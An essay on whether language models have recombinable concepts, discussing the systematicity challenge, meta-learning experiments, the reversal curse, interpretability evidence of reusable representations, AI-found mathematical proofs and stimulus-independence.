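A language model that writes a sentence nobody has written before has recombined words. It is harder to tell whether it has recombined concepts, because it might have learned which words can go where without forming separate representations of the things they stand for. Evans's generality constraint is about those representations, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether anything about neural networks would cause these representations to develop.

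### The systematicity argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn started the argument in 1988 by observing that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) call a mind "punctate" if it could understand only one of these sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why no such minds seem to exist.

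If thoughts consist of symbols, it is easy to explain why a thinker who can think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire can also think that Bill introduced Claire to Ann. The first thought can be written as *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*), where *I* stands for introducing and the other letters for Ann, Bill and Claire. To build it, the thinker needs the four symbols and a way of putting names into slots. With these it can also build *I*(*b*, *c*, *a*) and the other arrangements, six in all (3 × 2 × 1). The same structure explains some of the conclusions the thinker can draw. For example, it can replace *a* with "someone" to conclude that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and it can replace *b* or *c* in the same way.

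A neural network might instead represent the whole event as one pattern of activity across thousands of units, with no part of the pattern standing for Ann. It might learn during training to represent the other arrangements too, but nothing about the network guarantees this.

Goodale and Mascarenhas use a language with four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, to show what an account of systematicity must explain. A speaker who memorized a list of all four would behave perfectly systematically, but a speaker could just as easily memorize a list of three. If every speaker had all four sentences, memorization wouldn't explain why.

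*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) quotes Fodor and Pylyshyn as having "no principled objection" to the idea that networks implement a mind made of symbols. But they thought that the explanation would then lie in the symbols, and that the network would matter only as their implementation. So they weren't asking whether a network *can* behave systematically.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a reply by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who argued that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. For example, a machine could have symbols for John, Mary and loving, plus a rule that only John can come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that one could build such a machine, but point out that its rule contains an extra restriction, which would need explaining. Symbols therefore make systematicity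 the default, but don't guarantee it. This is a good answer to Aizawa, though it leaves open whether the right training could make systematicity the default for networks too.

Some networks could have concepts even if Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge remains unmet, so deciding whether a particular model has them doesn't require answering it. If training happened to give a model separate, reusable representations of Ann and of introducing, the model would have both concepts, even if slightly different training would have produced a network without them. A network could also behave systematically by using a very long list, so its behavior alone wouldn't show that it has concepts.

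### A network trained to recombine

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met the challenge. Their task, as Goodale and Mascarenhas describe it, used small invented languages. Each language had four words for colors and three words that were instructions for arranging them.

Suppose the network receives examples in which "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a green one and "kiki" a blue one, while "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" three green ones. It must then interpret "kiki blicket". To reach the correct answer, three blue discs, it has to infer that "blicket" means "three times" and apply this to "kiki", which has appeared only alone.

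The test languages also had an instruction for putting one color on both sides of another ("surround") and one for swapping the sequences before and after the instruction word ("after"). With English words in place of the invented ones, a harder question is "red surround blue after blue thrice". Here "red surround blue" gives red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" gives blue, blue, blue. "After" swaps the two, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red.

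Lake and Baroni trained the network on many such languages, and the meanings of the words changed from one language to the next. Each training item was a single long string containing the question and all the examples. Memorizing what "dax" meant would have been useless, so the network had to get the meanings from the examples in that string. After training, its weights stayed fixed. Lake and Baroni called this method meta-learning for compositionality.

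People took the same kind of test without such training. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that the network was as accurate as people and made similar kinds of mistakes. GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, scored 58 percent on the task.

Lake and Baroni's system is a small, special-purpose network, not a current language model. Its entire vocabulary is eight invented words and six colors. Its successes and failures show how one kind of training affects one kind of network, but they aren't direct evidence of what a large model can do.

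#### Where the network failed

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept Lake and Baroni's examples and asked 100 new questions, trying each with every assignment of words to colors. The network answered 51 of the questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

One of the hard questions had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". The network answered it correctly 46 percent of the time, although it could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice". Its accuracy also depended on which color it had seen only on its own. With green it was right 62 percent of the time, and with yellow only 16 percent. Shuffling the examples raised its overall accuracy to 64 percent. A system with a general rule for "surround" should be as accurate with yellow as with green, whatever the order of the examples.

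The network was trained only on instructions that turned a color into two to eight discs. When Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it examples of an instruction that meant "nine times" or "once", it couldn't apply the instruction to a new color. It couldn't even copy the answer when the question was one of the examples it had been given.

A network can also fail within the range it practiced, which is more surprising than failing outside it. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of the network, which answered 95.2 percent of the standard test questions correctly. They then gave it two instructions of a familiar kind, one that swapped the colors on either side and one that kept them in order. The network could reproduce every example, but when a question chained swap, keep and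 swap, it never gave the right answer. It usually answered as if all three instructions were swaps.

Yet when Willkomm and colleagues asked the network for the inner part of the chain separately, and then for the outer step with the inner result filled in, it got both right 98.8 percent of the time. It had to answer each question immediately, so it couldn't write down the first result and use it in the next step. Current reasoning models can, which is a good reason not to expect them to fail in the same way.

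In another comparison, the network scored 95 percent on new pairings of familiar parts of rules. But when Willkomm and colleagues changed something that had been the same throughout training, such as the position of the instruction word, scores on new questions fell to between 13 and 45 percent. This suggests that the network had learned to put new colors into patterns it had practiced instead of learning general rules. It was bad at working out a new pattern from the examples.

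Millière and Buckner draw a similar distinction between putting known words into familiar structures and applying rules to make new structures. In tests with artificial languages, ordinary networks of the kind behind language models did the first almost perfectly but failed almost completely at the second. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks in the tests.

Evans's constraint mostly concerns the first ability, since the thought that Ann is short has the same structure as the thought that Ann is tall. A network that can't build longer or deeper structures than it has practiced could still satisfy the constraint. The failure with red and blue is more damaging because only the color changes and the structure is familiar.

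Nobody has tested people under most of these new conditions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. It is hard to imagine an adult learning "three times" and "five times" but not "four times", as one network trained without that number did. But people do get confused by long chains of instructions, so some of the comparison remains a guess.

### The reversal curse

Full-size language models also fail at a simpler task, reversing a fact they have learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on made-up facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact was worded in 30 ways, always with the name and the description in the same order. When tested in that order, the model supplied the right name for a description 96.7 percent of the time and the right description for a name half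 the time. When tested in the opposite order, it was right at most 0.1 percent of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar result with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When given the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This result is harder to interpret than the one with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. Presumably far more sentences start from Tom Cruise than from his mother.

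*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two sides of "A is B" may not give its real inverse. Dogs are mammals, for example, but not all mammals are dogs. The invented facts avoid this problem because each description was meant to fit exactly one person.

#### Does it violate the generality constraint?

The model can recall that Daphne Barrington directed the film but not that the film's director is Daphne Barrington. This doesn't show that it has something close to a punctate mind, because Evans requires only that a thinker be able to *entertain* the second thought, and the model may be able to do that even if it can't recall it. Many people similarly understand a foreign word when they read it but can't produce it when they need it.

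The best evidence that models can entertain the reversed thought is that they have no trouble when the fact is in the prompt. *Latent learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads "Plato taught Aristotle" and then has to say who taught Aristotle. Models struggle when they have to recall the fact from their weights in the reverse of the order in which they learned it.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) argues for a more troubling interpretation, in which networks of this kind fail to bind what they learn about a thing into one concept. If so, a model might have one representation of Daphne Barrington for questions about her and another for answers that name her. It would then resemble Aguilera Dreyse's imaginary bee, which had one representation of yellow for flowers and another for hives.

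An experiment by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fits this interpretation. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data of a small language model. The model's success at reversing facts rose from almost zero to as much as 50 percent, although these sentences contain no information about whom Alice married. The added sentences probably helped by connecting Alice as the subject of a question with Alice as an answer. If so, ordinary training had left that connection weak.

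Another fix is to hide parts of a sentence during training and have the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this worked only if the training sometimes hid the first name, so that the model had to predict it. They also found that the models' activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. In one kind of model, a simple probe couldn't tell whether a step from a fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models had probably stored the fact and its reverse separately, although the probe would have missed a more complicated connection.

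Storing a fact twice doesn't show that a model lacks the concepts in it. A child may memorize 7 × 8 = 56 and 8 × 7 = 56 separately and still have one concept of seven. Two entries for a fact about a person would be evidence that the model lacks a single concept of that person only if they also represented the person differently. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations at the point where the model gives its answer, so their results don't show whether the entries differ in this way.

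#### The curse today

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They looked at facts that a model could complete when given the original passage up to the missing word. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of these facts in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two.

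The gap disappeared when the models only had to choose among several answers. Reversed questions were easier for nine of the models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to show that models encode the connection in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

A model could also pass the multiple-choice version using only the forward connection, from the band to the club. If Oasis were one of the options, the model could recall where Oasis first played and check whether that was the Boardwalk. But it would still be combining the band with the club in answer to a question that started from the club, which is enough to show that it can entertain the thought.

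The small gap for GPT-5 also doesn't prove that newer models can reverse facts that appeared in their training data in only one order, because many Wikipedia facts appear elsewhere in both orders. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts in one direction and then trained it to reason about what it had learned. On pure reversals, it did much better than chance but much worse than when the facts were in its prompt. It succeeded by proposing possible answers and checking them, though it often checked them badly.

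The reversal curse therefore still exists, but for well-known facts it is now a modest problem that reasoning mostly removes. The evidence favors a limit on retrieval over a violation of the generality constraint. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) adds a plausible explanation of why reasoning helps even with simple facts. Writing down related facts can lead the model to the one it needs, much as people try to remember someone's name by thinking of where they met.

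### Combining facts learned separately

Chaudhry and colleagues also tested whether Gemini could combine two facts it had learned from different documents. For example, a model that had learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded would have to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. The researchers used material that wasn't in Gemini's original training text, so that it couldn't have already learned the answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues, who used the same collection of facts, give the example that "gruds" are a type of "abmes".

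After training in reasoning, Gemini could combine facts stored in its weights about as well as when it had all the documents in its prompt. The ability also carried over to a second set of facts that was not used in the reasoning training. Earlier methods, which added the conclusions to the training data, did not improve performance on the second set.

In this task, the model has to use "abmes" both to classify gruds and to work out what else is true of them. The word has two roles, like the dolphins' sign for both a hoop to carry and a hoop to aim for. However, an invented word has little meaning apart from the facts that contain it, so the model could get the answer by matching the word across those facts. The result is good evidence that models can recombine what they have learned, but it doesn't show that ABMES is a rich concept for them.

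Small models still have trouble with some ordinary combinations. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested whether two small models could tell which part of a sentence a word like "not" applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", "not" applies to everything from "call" onward. After ten examples, Qwen3-4B got 76 percent right when asked to copy out the affected words, 33 percent when asked for only the last affected word, and none when asked to mark every word with a 0 or a 1.

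Anyone who can copy out the affected words knows which one comes last, so the low scores must come at least partly from the model's failure to work out what kind of answer the examples called for. They don't show that the model can't combine "not" with the rest of a sentence.

### Reusable parts inside networks

Yanaka and Yamamoto also looked for a reusable representation of each task inside the two models. They gave each model ten examples of a task and extracted a pattern of activity that seemed to represent the task. They then inserted this pattern while the model processed a new sentence without examples. With the pattern inserted, the models found the negating word in up to 80 or 90 percent of the cases that they had got right with examples. For finding the affected words, the figure was between 0 and 50 percent. The models seem to have had a reusable representation of finding the negating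 word, and at best a weaker one of finding the affected words.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that language models use shared representations of what a program does across different programming languages. It suggests that models develop these representations because programs in many languages reuse the same computations, so storing each computation once helps with prediction. If this is right, training on ordinary text and code may favor reusable parts. That would begin to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn by giving a reason to expect systematicity from a network.

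In the same work, though, a network with a different design predicted the next piece of text about as well but showed much weaker reuse at the place the researchers examined. It may have had a reusable representation elsewhere. Either way, good predictions didn't show how the network had organized what it had learned.

Larger models also contain representations that seem to stand for particular things. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss one in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was the subject. When researchers increased its activation, the model brought the bridge into conversations about unrelated topics, including the food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz regard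 this as a basic form of conceptual understanding, though radically different from a person's.

A representation of the bridge could be part of a thought, but to show recombination, researchers need to exchange one part for another and see whether the rest still works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its representation of Dallas led to one of Texas, which combined with a representation of naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

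In *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the same researchers replaced a model's representation of an operation instead of a thing. They prompted the model for the opposite of "small" and swapped its representation of opposites for one of synonyms. The model then output "little" instead of "large". If it had stored "the opposite of small is large" as a single response, there would have been no separate representation of opposites to replace.

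These experiments have much the same logic as asking the parrot Alex about the color and then the shape of one object, but they are better evidence because the researchers changed the parts directly. Their main weakness is that the researchers chose the prompts, so a model could have replaceable parts for capitals and opposites but undivided responses for many other things.

A thinker also has to keep track of which part goes with which. ANN, BILL and INTRODUCED are the same three concepts whether Ann introduced Bill or Bill introduced Ann. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models solve this problem, at least in some tasks, by attaching a shared label to things that belong together. If a prompt contains the sentence "Ann lives in Paris and Bill lives in Rome", the model adds one label to its representations of Ann and Paris and a different one to those of Bill and Rome.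 The labels are patterns of activity, so a network can do this without built-in symbols. Researchers still dispute whether this makes the network a symbol system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn might say.

### Proofs of open problems

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so the models had no proof to copy. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

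A model that finds a proof must be very good at choosing which ideas to combine, because it could not succeed just by producing plausible text until something passed the checker. Even a proof with only 100 steps, and ten plausible moves at each step, would leave 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, far too many for any computer. The model also has to keep track of each idea's role, because exchanging the two sides of a relation will usually ruin a proof.

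Language models' proofs of theorems are much stronger evidence of recombination than any of the tests with colored discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas's results, and those of Willkomm and colleagues, don't show that neural networks can't combine familiar ideas in new ways. Their network had to answer immediately, while the models that prove theorems can write down thousands of intermediate results.

But a proof uses only some of the possible combinations of concepts, and the generality constraint covers all of them. A model that can't think some of these combinations might still find a proof that doesn't need them, just as a dog that can think only six of its nine possible thoughts about other dogs might still manage very well. Tests that vary one element at a time are better at finding missing combinations. The proofs also involve concepts that mathematicians have defined precisely in writing,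 so they show little about whether a model can recombine a concept like TREE, which people partly learn by climbing trees.

Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically, so they could accept the proofs without changing their minds. To answer them, researchers would have to explain why training produces systematic networks rather than ones that can prove a theorem about *a* and *b* but not the same theorem about *b* and *a*.

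### Thinking without a stimulus

Camp's other requirement for full conceptual thought was stimulus-independence. A language model might seem to fail this requirement by design, because it generates each word in response to the preceding text.

Much of the text a language model responds to is its own. A reasoning model may write many pages before answering a short question. A person who does a long calculation on paper also responds to what is on the page, and nobody would call that person passive. It makes more sense to ask whether the *user's* words suggested the thought than whether the model was responding to text.

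Danón's grades of stimulus-independence help to classify these cases. When Claude went from Dallas to Texas, it represented something that the prompt didn't name but strongly cued, much as a bee that has followed a dance represents distant nectar. Gemini came closer to the third grade when it proposed names that might answer a reversed question, since those names were in its training data but not in the question. A model seems to reach the fourth grade when it comes up with a new intermediate result because that result would help to prove a theorem. It has then connected things that, as far as we know, nobody had connected before.

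A language model can work out steps toward a proof whether or not it wants one. The user supplies the goal, but the chimpanzees that brought sticks to a termite nest probably got theirs from hunger, and their planning was no less impressive for that.

Models can now keep this up for a long time. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, on the third day of a run. By then the original request probably explained very little about what the model was considering. But systems like this usually include a program that keeps sending the model results and further instructions, so some of this independence from the request may belong to the model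 and the program together rather than to the model alone.

If Quilty-Dunn is right that stimulus-independence isn't necessary for having a concept, a model that does nothing between prompts could still have many concepts. Its long chains of reasoning matter mainly as evidence that it can use a representation when the user's words didn't call for it. Researchers could strengthen this evidence by deleting every mention of a useful idea from a model's written reasoning and letting it continue. If the model returned to the idea far more often than it did when given a different goal, neither the prompt nor the remaining reasoning could explain why, and the best explanation would be that it had thought of the idea as a way to reach the goal.
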